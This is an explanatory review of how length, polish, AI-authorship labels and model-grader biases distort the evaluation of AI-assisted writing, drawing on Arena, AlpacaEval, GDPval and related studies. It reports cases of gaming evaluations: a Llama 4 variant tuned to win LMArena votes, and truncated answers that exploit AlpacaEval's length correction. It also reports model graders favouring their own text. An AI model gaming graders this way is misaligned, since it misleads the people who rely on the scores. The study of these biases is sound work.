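Adding the two equations gives Q = 7.0 percentage points, and subtracting them gives L = 13.3. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original 20.3-point advantage. At equal length, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57% of the time, but this estimate is considerably uncertain because only 12 lawyers took part.

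Not all of the effect is polish bias. Claude may have used the extra words to add useful analysis, in which case the longer version of a weaker answer was better. But one result suggests that lawyers reacted to length more crudely. In the original comparisons, they were no more likely to choose the longer answer when it was over 960 words longer than when the gap was a few hundred words or less. If they were rewarding extra content, a much longer answer should usually have had a bigger advantage, unless the extra material was mostly padding.

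Experience may matter too, though the two groups compared here were small. Lawyers with three years' experience or less chose the answer intended to be better in about 75% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in about 56%. That answer was almost always the longer one, so the senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about what makes a good legal document.

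The poor results for rubrics also have more than one possible explanation. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers of different quality received on each criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics may have been too crude to detect better reasoning. Alternatively, the answer Claude gave when told to write a "good" one may have contained most of the same legal points as the answer it gave when told to write an "excellent" one. In that case, the ties correctly reflected how little the answers differed in substance, while the pairwise verdicts reflected a difference in length.

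The researchers did not repeat the length test with rubrics, so there is no direct evidence about whether rubrics or pairwise comparisons are less affected by polish. The estimated 57% for pairwise comparisons at equal length is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the rubric figure covers a different set of pairs and is not adjusted for length.

A rubric still separates substance from polish better, because graders can score a correct calculation on one line and layout on another. It also lets an outsider see where the points came from. In five of the BigLaw Bench rubrics the researchers examined, 80% of the items concerned the qualities they had tried to vary, mainly completeness, and most of the others concerned formatting, style or penalties for errors. Separating substance from polish this way depends on graders checking each item, because the halo effect can distort rubric scores too.

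Pairwise comparison also took lawyers less than half as long, and it can reward a persuasive argument or a clever strategy that nobody thought to put in a rubric. It suits questions such as which of two documents a client would prefer. But the verdict alone doesn't show whether the client would prefer that document for the right reasons.

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, uses both a rubric for the verifiable parts of office tasks and separate pairwise comparisons for analysis and presentation. Graders may still rate the analysis higher when the document looks attractive, but a large lead in presentation alone would at least be visible. The headline score combines all three measures. On a later version of the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a combined rating of 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 1796. These ratings don't show which model has the better analysis,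 so a company that cares mainly about correct work needs the separate scores.

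## What happens when readers recognise AI writing or are told of it

GDPval's experts compared unlabelled deliverables, but some may have recognised the model's work by its em dashes and stray black squares. The effect on a trial depends on how often graders recognise AI writing and how doing so changes their scores. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions in separate experiments.

### Can readers tell?

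People who often use AI for writing can be very good at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. AI models wrote the other half from the titles and subtitles of the human articles.

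The table shows how readers did on the first 60 articles, half of which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. The untrained readers used AI models only for tasks other than writing, or not at all.

| | Four untrained readers | Five frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 52% | 3% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The untrained readers' accuracy was close to chance, yet they were almost as confident as the frequent users. The frequent users then read another 240 articles, some of them by other models. For the last batch, the researchers gave the model a list of the clues these readers used and told it to avoid them. A majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

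Individual readers were less reliable. One recognised every article by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none of the ones written to evade detection. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro often used both. Another mistook 30% of the human articles in one batch for AI.

Frequent AI users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words common in AI writing such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure, such as lists of three, in 36% and grammar in 25%. They also noticed a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. Untrained readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, whereas the frequent users knew that people make more mistakes than AI does. Polished writing can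 therefore make some graders more suspicious and others less so.

The five frequent users are not typical graders. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader among their first five and then recruited four more with similar habits. All five were looking for AI text, and every AI article came entirely from a model. In a trial, graders have other things to attend to, and participants may have edited the AI's text.

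In the three-term model, the change in suspicion is the share of AI texts that graders suspect minus the share of human texts they suspect. It is 0.05 for the untrained readers and 0.89 for the frequent users. Even a strong dislike of AI writing among untrained graders would hardly change the measured gain, because they suspect human texts almost as often as AI texts.

### Classmates and exam markers

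In *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025), researchers at Lund University studied 118 computer science students who wrote short reports for a course on cognition. The students chose whether to write alone, have AI revise their own draft, or have AI write a draft that they checked and revised. Each student rated three anonymous classmates' reports from 1 to 5 and guessed which method each classmate had used.

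| How the classmate wrote the report | Guessed correctly | Guessed "no AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67% | 67% |
| AI revised the student's draft | 38% | 49% |
| AI wrote the draft | 34% | about a third |

With three options, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the researchers conclude that students could not identify AI-drafted reports. That is true of the exact method, since students could not tell drafting from revising. But the last column shows that they suspected some use of AI in about two thirds of the AI-drafted reports, compared with one third of the reports that classmates wrote alone.

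Students rated AI-drafted reports 0.55 points higher (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) for how well written they were than reports without AI, which averaged 3.62. The other ratings, such as whether the author seemed competent or used concepts correctly, did not clearly differ.

Perhaps these readers gave credit for polish only on the form's questions about it. Or a halo effect may have raised the other ratings while suspicion lowered them. The researchers similarly suggest that rougher prose may have convinced readers that a competent student had written it. The reports may also have differed in substance, because students chose their own method and few of those who let AI write the draft attempted the optional part of the final assignment.

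An earlier test shows that markers may notice little AI writing when nobody asks them to guess which answers are AI-written. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues used fake student accounts to submit 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in summer 2023. The university did not allow AI in exams, and it advised markers to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true.

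Markers flagged four of the 63 AI-written submissions and mentioned AI in two of those cases. The rest scored on average a little more than 5 percentage points higher than real students' work, or just over half a degree classification. In a final-year module, however, the three AI essays scored towards the lower end.

Markers may have recognised some of the 94% of GPT-4 answers that they did not flag. Flagging an answer raises a possible case of misconduct, so a marker with only a mild suspicion may let it pass. Scarfe and colleagues did not check the answers' accuracy separately, so the higher marks for GPT-4's answers may reflect substance, polish or both.

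### Excerpts in the style of famous authors

Literary prose gives the clearest example of experts and other readers reacting differently to the same AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the 50 authors, training it further on each author's complete works.

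The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing who had written them. No writer judged their own work. The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than the underlying choices. Experts' odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned model's style, for instance, means that they chose its excerpt 74% of the time. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so with a win rate of p it equals:

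odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The table uses this relation to turn all the odds ratios into the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won.

| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model: better written | 58% | 70% |

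General readers preferred the excerpts produced by ordinary prompting to those by trained writers, while experts preferred the trained writers' work, so a study that recruited only one group would have reached a different conclusion from a study that recruited only the other. Experts also agreed with each other about the quality of the prompted excerpts far more (kappa = 0.41) than general readers did (kappa = 0.08).

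Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that experts disliked the prompted excerpts partly because of their recognisable AI style. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of these excerpts, none of the human ones and 3% of the fine-tuned model's. As Pangram's score rose from 0 to 1, the odds that an expert would choose an excerpt as closer to the author's style fell by a factor of 6.3.

The Pangram score adds little evidence because it separated the prompted excerpts from the human ones almost perfectly, which made it nearly equivalent to a record of who wrote each excerpt. The experts' odds ratio of 0.16 for style already corresponds to a factor of about 6.3 in favour of human writing.

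In a further analysis, the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, and three measured style features together accounted for 25%. Most of the experts' dislike therefore came from something else, possibly weaker imagery, a flat narrator or other signs of AI that the researchers did not measure. For the fine-tuned model, clichés contributed almost nothing.

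Fine-tuning made the text harder to detect and more popular with experts, but that does not prove experts preferred it because it was harder to detect. Training on an author's complete works probably improved the imitation in many ways. The fine-tuned excerpts also came only from GPT-4o and covered only 30 living authors, whereas the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered all 50 authors.

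Pangram's score doesn't measure whether readers believed a text was AI-written. Some experts may have recognised AI writing and marked it down for that reason, while others may have disliked a cliché without wondering where it came from. Clichés are a fault in literary prose, so a lower rating for them would be fair.

### Swapping the labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of readers' beliefs about authorship by changing only the label on a text. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own versions in the same styles, such as a sonnet, Cockney dialect or science fiction. 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched the intended style. Some saw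 no labels, some saw true labels, and others saw labels that credited each passage to the wrong author.

| Share who chose GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in all three conditions, and the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so the labels must have caused the differences. True labels lowered people's preference for GPT-4's passages by 7.5 percentage points, which turned a small lead into a rough tie. If recognising AI text has the same effect as reading a label, a complete failure of blinding would lower it by about as much.

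Recognition may lower ratings less than the experiment suggests, because the human label named Queneau and some people may have deferred to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but they tested only AI models. People decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, which suggests that some relied on the label instead of reading more closely.

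A strict stylistic rule makes it possible to check substance. In one exercise that bans the letter "e", GPT-4's passage used it nine times. When the passage was correctly labelled, 39% of people chose it, compared with 18% when it was credited to a human, so there is no sign that people were more forgiving of mistakes they attributed to a human. These figures are imprecise because only about 30 people judged the pair in each condition. AI models chose the passage more often when it was credited to a human (64%) than when it was correctly labelled (29%), and one wrongly praised it for avoiding the letter "e" throughout.

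In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14. Swapping the labels reversed a model's choice in about a third of cases, and its explanation usually changed to match. Several models called Queneau's Cockney spelling authentic under a human label but incomprehensible or a caricature under an AI label. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal why they chose. But someone checking a verdict by reading the explanation could find it convincing whichever way the model had chosen. This bias depends on the label, unlike self-preference, which can affect a model's verdict on unlabelled text.

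More recent work suggests that the bias depends on how much credit the label gives to AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI models reviewed scientific papers with different statements about AI use. All the models gave significantly lower ratings when the statement named an AI as the author, but none did when it disclosed help with writing, code or research. Most trials of AI assistance are closer to AI help than to AI authorship, although many participants in the office writing and consulting trials handed in text written almost entirely by the model.

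### Telling graders how a text was made

In an earlier experiment, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories from people who wrote alone, had ChatGPT edit their drafts, or had ChatGPT write the first draft. Then 786 online raters gave the texts up to five stars. The researchers told a random half of the raters whether and how the writers had used ChatGPT.

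Telling raters that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered their ratings of both essays and stories. Telling them it had only edited the text lowered ratings of stories but had no significant effect on ratings of essays. Raters also disagreed more about AI-drafted essays when they knew ChatGPT had written the draft. Raters who were confident in their own writing took off 0.32 stars for an AI-drafted essay, while less confident raters took off 0.23.

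The raters may have been judging the writers as well as the texts. They also had to say whether each writer deserved a bonus, and it is reasonable to give less credit to someone who let ChatGPT do most of the work. In a trial that measures the quality of the work itself, lowering the rating for that reason would be a bias.

Raters who knew little about ChatGPT accounted for most of the penalty for AI-drafted texts, and took off 0.39 stars for essays. They are probably also the raters least able to recognise AI writing without a label. If they suspect AI use in AI texts only 5 percentage points more often than in human ones, like the untrained readers in Russell and colleagues' study, the penalty would lower the measured gain by only 0.02 stars (0.39 × 0.05). Studies that label AI texts may therefore overstate the penalty in a blinded trial. But raters who knew ChatGPT well still took off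 0.26 stars for stories it had edited, so familiarity does not always make raters more lenient.

Knowing that AI was used can also make readers more favourable. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people who learned that AI had helped with a research abstract expressed more trust in it. Without disclosure, readers often became suspicious, even of abstracts written entirely by people. This is weaker evidence that disclosure raises quality ratings, because trust is not the same as quality and readers may have been rewarding honesty. A grader who spots undisclosed AI use has no such reason to be generous.

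When graders recognise AI writing or are told of it, some may lower their ratings and others may raise them. So far, the evidence for lower ratings is stronger, at least for essays and literary writing.

### Asking graders to guess

Researchers can test blinding by asking graders, after they have scored a piece of work, how likely they think it is that AI was involved. Asking earlier could make graders look for signs of AI and change their scores. If graders suspect AI about as often in work from the AI group as in work from the other group, blinding probably worked.

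Graders also need a way to say that they cannot tell. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 people which of two opinion pieces "was written by a human", although both writers had used a chatbot. They chose 54% of the time the writer who had been warned about AI detection. Because they could not answer "neither", every answer named a human author, even where most of the text came from AI.

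The next step is to compare the scores of work that graders suspected of using AI with those of work they did not. Graders with no bias can still produce a difference, so it is not necessarily a penalty for AI. Suppose 100 people in a trial use AI. Fifty edit the text carefully and deserve a 5, while fifty paste it in and deserve a 4. Graders give exactly these scores, but they suspect AI in 20% of the edited texts and 70% of the pasted ones.

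| | Edited texts (score 5) | Pasted texts (score 4) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 10 | 35 | 4.22 |
| Not suspected | 40 | 15 | 4.73 |

The suspected texts score half a point lower only because weaker texts were easier to spot as AI writing. The opposite error can occur if graders suspect the best work because it seems too good to be true, since its high quality can then hide a real penalty for suspected AI use.

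In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), university admissions staff scored essays and rated how likely each was to be AI-written. Their guesses were informative but far from perfect. The detector GPTZero agreed with about 70% of their "human" guesses and 68% of their "AI" guesses. Essays that staff considered very likely to be AI-written received much lower scores, but the researchers acknowledge that weaknesses in the essays themselves could explain this.

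Comparing different graders' scores for the same text removes differences in quality between texts. It does not prove that suspecting AI lowers scores, because graders who suspect AI may be harsher in general, or may have guessed "AI" because the text seemed poor. If one group guesses and another scores, the scorers' low opinion of a text can't influence the guesses, but both groups may still react to the same flaws.

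A better test would be to show graders the same work with randomly assigned labels, telling some that AI had helped and others that it had not. The difference in scores estimates *c*, the weight of suspicion in the three-term model, and the guesses of graders who saw no label show how much suspicion differed between the groups. Multiplying *c* by that difference in suspicion gives a rough correction for the main trial. The correction may be too large, because graders who see a label are told outright what most graders would only suspect.

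## Chatbot rankings corrected for length and formatting

The largest collection of votes on AI writing comes from Arena, a public ranking that began as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors see the models' names only after voting. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for everyday chat. Visitors vote without a rubric and can reward polish as freely as the graders in a trial. Since 2024, Arena's operators have tried to remove part of that effect with a style adjustment, a statistical correction for length and formatting.

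### From votes to scores

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

chance that A beats B = logistic(strength A − strength B)

logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here e is the constant 2.718. A difference in strength of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

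Multiplying a difference in strength by about 174 converts it to the Elo points used for GDPval-AA. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Arena's chat ranking with 1,527 points, seven more than the next model, so it should win about 51% of their comparisons. It should beat the tenth-place model, which is 26 points behind, about 54% of the time.

The style adjustment adds a term:

chance that A beats B = logistic(strength A − strength B + w × z)

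The difference in style, z, is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's in a particular comparison. The weight w is how strongly that difference sways voters. If there are several style features, each has its own w and z, and the model adds up the products. For length, Arena uses:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes 20 extra words count for more in a short answer. Comparing 40 words with 20 gives a z of 0.33, while comparing 520 with 500 gives 0.02.

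Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.405, or 70 Elo points. A's answers have 600 words and B's have 300, so z is 0.33. If w is 0.9, length contributes 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30 to A's lead. The remaining 0.105 means that A would win about 53% of comparisons between answers of equal length, a lead of 18 Elo points instead of 70.

The regression estimates the weight for length from the votes, based on whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. It pools this information across all models, then uses the result to adjust the scores of models that usually write at length.

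### Which models moved in 2024

LMSYS, the research group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced the adjustment in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). It had noticed that OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. LMSYS estimated the weights for length and three kinds of formatting, first together and then separately.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
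|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

LMSYS rescaled the features to make their weights comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time, a weaker effect than the 65% among the law professors. One more unit of lists, headings or bold text raises the chance of winning to 51% at most. The formatting weights are larger when the analysis leaves out length, probably because longer answers also tend to have more lists and headings.

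The next table shows how six models' overall ranks changed. Models with similar scores can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

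The small models from OpenAI and xAI fell, while the two Claude models rose. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but after adjustment for both length and formatting it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts. The leader did not change, so style affected the middle of the rankings more than the top.

### Correcting a model judge

AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark with an AI judge, had a similar problem. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt could change this score. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

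The correction uses a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then predicts the win rate with the length difference set to zero. The corrected win rate was 41.9% for the concise version and 51.6% for the detailed version. The concise version may still score below 50% because it left out useful information.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was just short of statistically significant. OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023, which wrote short answers, climbed 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell.

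The corrected scores' closer match with Chatbot Arena's ranking suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than people did, and that the correction brought its ratings closer to human preferences. The match does not prove that the corrected scores measure substance, because Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced its own style adjustment and its ranking still included any credit voters gave for length.

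The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters and left its best ones intact. The regression attributed the bad results to length and predicted that the model would do much better with longer answers, which raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length weight reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved another model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by asking for different lengths, without cutting any answers.

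### A version of Llama 4 tuned for voters

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental, chat-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's chatbot rankings. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked second without style adjustment and fifth with it. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version of Maverick later ranked 32nd.

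In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its policies.

The adjustment moved the experimental version down by three places, far fewer than the 27 that separated it from the standard version. Some of the remaining difference may reflect substance, since the two models were not identical. Many models on the leaderboard also had similar scores, so a small difference in score could span many places. But the adjustment covered only length, headings, lists and bold text, so it could not remove the effects of style features it didn't measure. That month, Arena tested an extended version that also counted emoji and had an AI model classify each answer's tone. Under this version, the experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, while Claude 3.7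 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

### Showdown and later changes

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking run by Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. Showdown occasionally interrupts users' ordinary chats and asks them to compare the next answer with one from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI's adjustments for length, formatting and loading time together moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

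Formatting can also depend on how a model delivers its text. OpenAI's o3 often sent plain text to Showdown, without the codes for headings and bold type. Adjusting for formatting alone moved it from ninth to fifth, but applying all three adjustments put it back in ninth.

Arena still uses the Bradley-Terry model with a style adjustment. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, found that the style weights had stayed fairly stable over time. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the company returned its ranking of search tools to the plain model because style affected those votes differently.

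The changelog also describes new corrections in May 2026, after Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into chats with a single model. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

In June, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signals from people's behaviour, such as whether they download a file, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. It also measures how often an agent's computer commands fail. This is closer to an outcome check than a vote is, although an AI model decides which failures count. Downloads are weaker evidence because people may download an attractive file before checking its contents.

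### When a longer answer says more

The main objection to adjusting for length is that extra words may add useful content, as with the law professors' answers, so the adjustment can also remove credit for substance.

In the invented example, w was 0.9. Part of this may be credit for length itself, and part may be credit for the useful content that tends to come with it. The regression estimates only their sum. Here are two possibilities that would produce exactly the same votes:

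| | Credit for length itself | Credit for added content | A's lead without credit for length itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words are padding | 0.9 | 0 | 18 points |
| Extra words are mostly useful | 0.2 | 0.7 | 59 points |

The adjusted ranking would show a lead of 18 points in both cases. In the second case, it would remove 41 points that A earned with better content. More votes would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise but would not show how to divide it.

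The adjustment can also be too small. If models ramble when they don't know the answer and voters notice the mistakes, long answers lose some votes for being wrong, which makes voters seem less fond of length than they are. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality, for instance when a model explains its reasoning.

Showdown's adjustment for loading time raises the same problem. Users tended to prefer slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that the wait may have made them expect careful work. But models that reason before they answer are also slower, and reasoning helped on difficult prompts in Scale AI's comparisons of Claude models. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh place, and part of that drop may be a penalty for better answers.

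To separate style from content, researchers could copy an answer, remove the heading and bold formatting from the copy, and randomly show voters one of the two versions against the same rival answer. Because the words are identical, any difference in win rate must come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

Length is harder to test this way, because someone has to check that the longer version adds no information. In the test where Claude lengthened weaker legal answers, it was uncertain whether the longer versions added any. Researchers can also keep style constant and change the content, much as Wu and Aji did by planting factual errors in fluent answers. But experiments on formatting would only measure how much credit voters give it, without showing how much of that credit is deserved.

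### Rankings checked against known answers

Recent evidence suggests that style may distort model rankings less than these problems imply. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took questions with known answers from five benchmarks, from school mathematics to graduate-level science. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark's questions in their own words. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model then compared pairs of answers, without the solution, and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. The researchers turned these choices into a Bradley-Terry ranking and compared it with the models' actual accuracy.

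The rank correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the ranking put about 4 of the 66 pairs of models in the wrong order. Adjusting for length, formatting and the judge's possible preference for OpenAI models made little difference.

Agreement was weaker on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. The judge could answer only 4.9% of these questions itself. Comparing answers still worked better than having the judge mark each one right or wrong, which put 38% of pairs in the wrong order.

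The small effect of style is surprising because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on something other than correctness. Even then, the more accurate model tended to win. One reason is that weak models often kept going after giving their answer, repeating a phrase or inventing another question. The researchers found such repetition in almost 98% of the tiny Qwen3-0.6B's answers on one benchmark, and in none of GPT-4o's.

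Remeli and Hardt tested whether repetition affected the verdicts by adding it to otherwise unchanged answers, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The first answer originally won 65% of the time. Its win rate fell to 29% when they added repetition to it and rose to 81% when they added repetition to the second answer. But when only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect. A regression on votes cannot replace this kind of experiment, although this one tested a conspicuous fault rather than the attractive formatting that worried LMSYS.

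The study is good evidence that pairwise comparisons can rank models by accuracy, but the conditions were favourable. The judge had instructions to look for the correct answer, whereas Arena's visitors vote for whichever answer they prefer, often on questions with no right answer. The models also differed widely in ability, while those at the top of Arena are only a few points apart. Remeli and Hardt did not test models tuned to win votes, as Meta had done with Llama 4.

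An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models had been trained to behave. Both results may be right, since a judge that checks answers for correctness should reward style less than one that chooses by preference.

### The size of a gain

Even a ranking in the correct order can exaggerate the differences between models. Suppose four models would score 1000, 1020, 1040 and 1060 if voters considered only substance. The better models are also more polished, which adds 0, 30, 60 and 90 points to their respective scores. The order stays the same, but the gap between first and last grows from 60 points to 150. The scores now imply that voters prefer the best model to the worst 70% of the time, compared with 59% if they ignored polish.

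In a trial of AI assistance, the size of such a gap matters most, because an employer who knows only that the AI group did better can't judge whether the improvement is worth paying for. Remeli and Hardt found that score differences also tracked differences in accuracy fairly well, but converting score differences into accuracy differences requires known answers, which most trials lack. They accept that style may affect absolute measurements even when it barely changes the ranking.

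Polish is also likely to differ more in a trial than in a ranking of chatbots. Most leading models write fluently, so voters who compare them see less difference in polish. A trial compares AI-assisted text with the work of people who may be tired, hurried or writing in a second language. Better polish also doesn't always come with better substance. BCG's consultants, for example, wrote more persuasive notes with GPT-4 but chose the wrong brand more often.

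Researchers could control for length when analyzing a trial, but this would have the same weakness as in a chatbot ranking. It could also undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who writes 800 words without AI may know the subject unusually well, while almost anyone can get 800 words from a chatbot. Comparing texts of equal length would then match unusually knowledgeable people without AI against ordinary people with it, which could make AI look less helpful than it was.

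## AI models as graders

Trials of AI assistance can produce thousands of texts, and human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a model grader, an AI model that scores or compares pieces of work. GPT-4 graded the BCG consultants' shoe plans, GPT-5-mini graded the replies about business problems in Argentina, and OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval.

Grading with an AI model can cost far less than grading with people. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 people wrote captions for 20 photographs each, and three graduate students and OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded every caption. The students took 54 hours on average and cost $6,480 in total, or about $1.56 per caption. GPT-4o cost $11.67, less than a third of a cent per caption, and one of the researchers spent a day writing and running the program.

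To grade a text with a model, a program sends the model a rubric, a description of its job, the text and a format for the score. It usually makes a fresh request for each text, then reads the score from the reply. Almog and colleagues used a model to score captions from 0 to 3 on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. When they asked for all three scores in one request, the model sometimes gave several criteria the same score and justification, so they sent a separate request for each criterion.

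Model graders are also consistent. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine models score each application four times. The standard deviation of the four scores averaged half a point or less on a 10-point scale. As in the Argentine trial, this consistency does not make the scores correct.

### Length, order and self-preference

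Model graders' preference for long answers has been known almost as long as the graders have been in use. Saito and colleagues described it in 2023, and AlpacaEval added a correction for length a year later.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed that models often change their verdict when two answers swap places. The usual fix is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes a simple preference for the first answer, but a model that is easily swayed by order may not be judging the content well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton found that swapping the order of two research proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models that changed most tended to be less accurate even after averaging.

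The third fault is self-preference, a model grader's tendency to overrate text that it or a similar model wrote. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked this tendency to models' ability to recognise their own text.

One proposed explanation is that models favour text they find predictable. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so researchers can measure how predictable it finds a whole text:

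perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability of each word))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. Models write by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them, and text from models with similar training often does too. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. If low perplexity explains why models favour their own text, a grader can do so without recognising the text as its own.

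A high score for its own work does not prove that a model is biased, because the work may be good. Researchers therefore compare its scores with those of other graders:

self-preference = (its score for its own text − its score for other text) − (the same difference in other graders' scores)

The other graders can be people or different models. Different models make a weaker comparison because any preference they share with the first model cancels out.

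### Job applications written by eleven models

Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. Since every model wrote for every candidate, differences between candidates cannot explain why one model's letters scored higher than another's.

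When evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the evaluators' own averages. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

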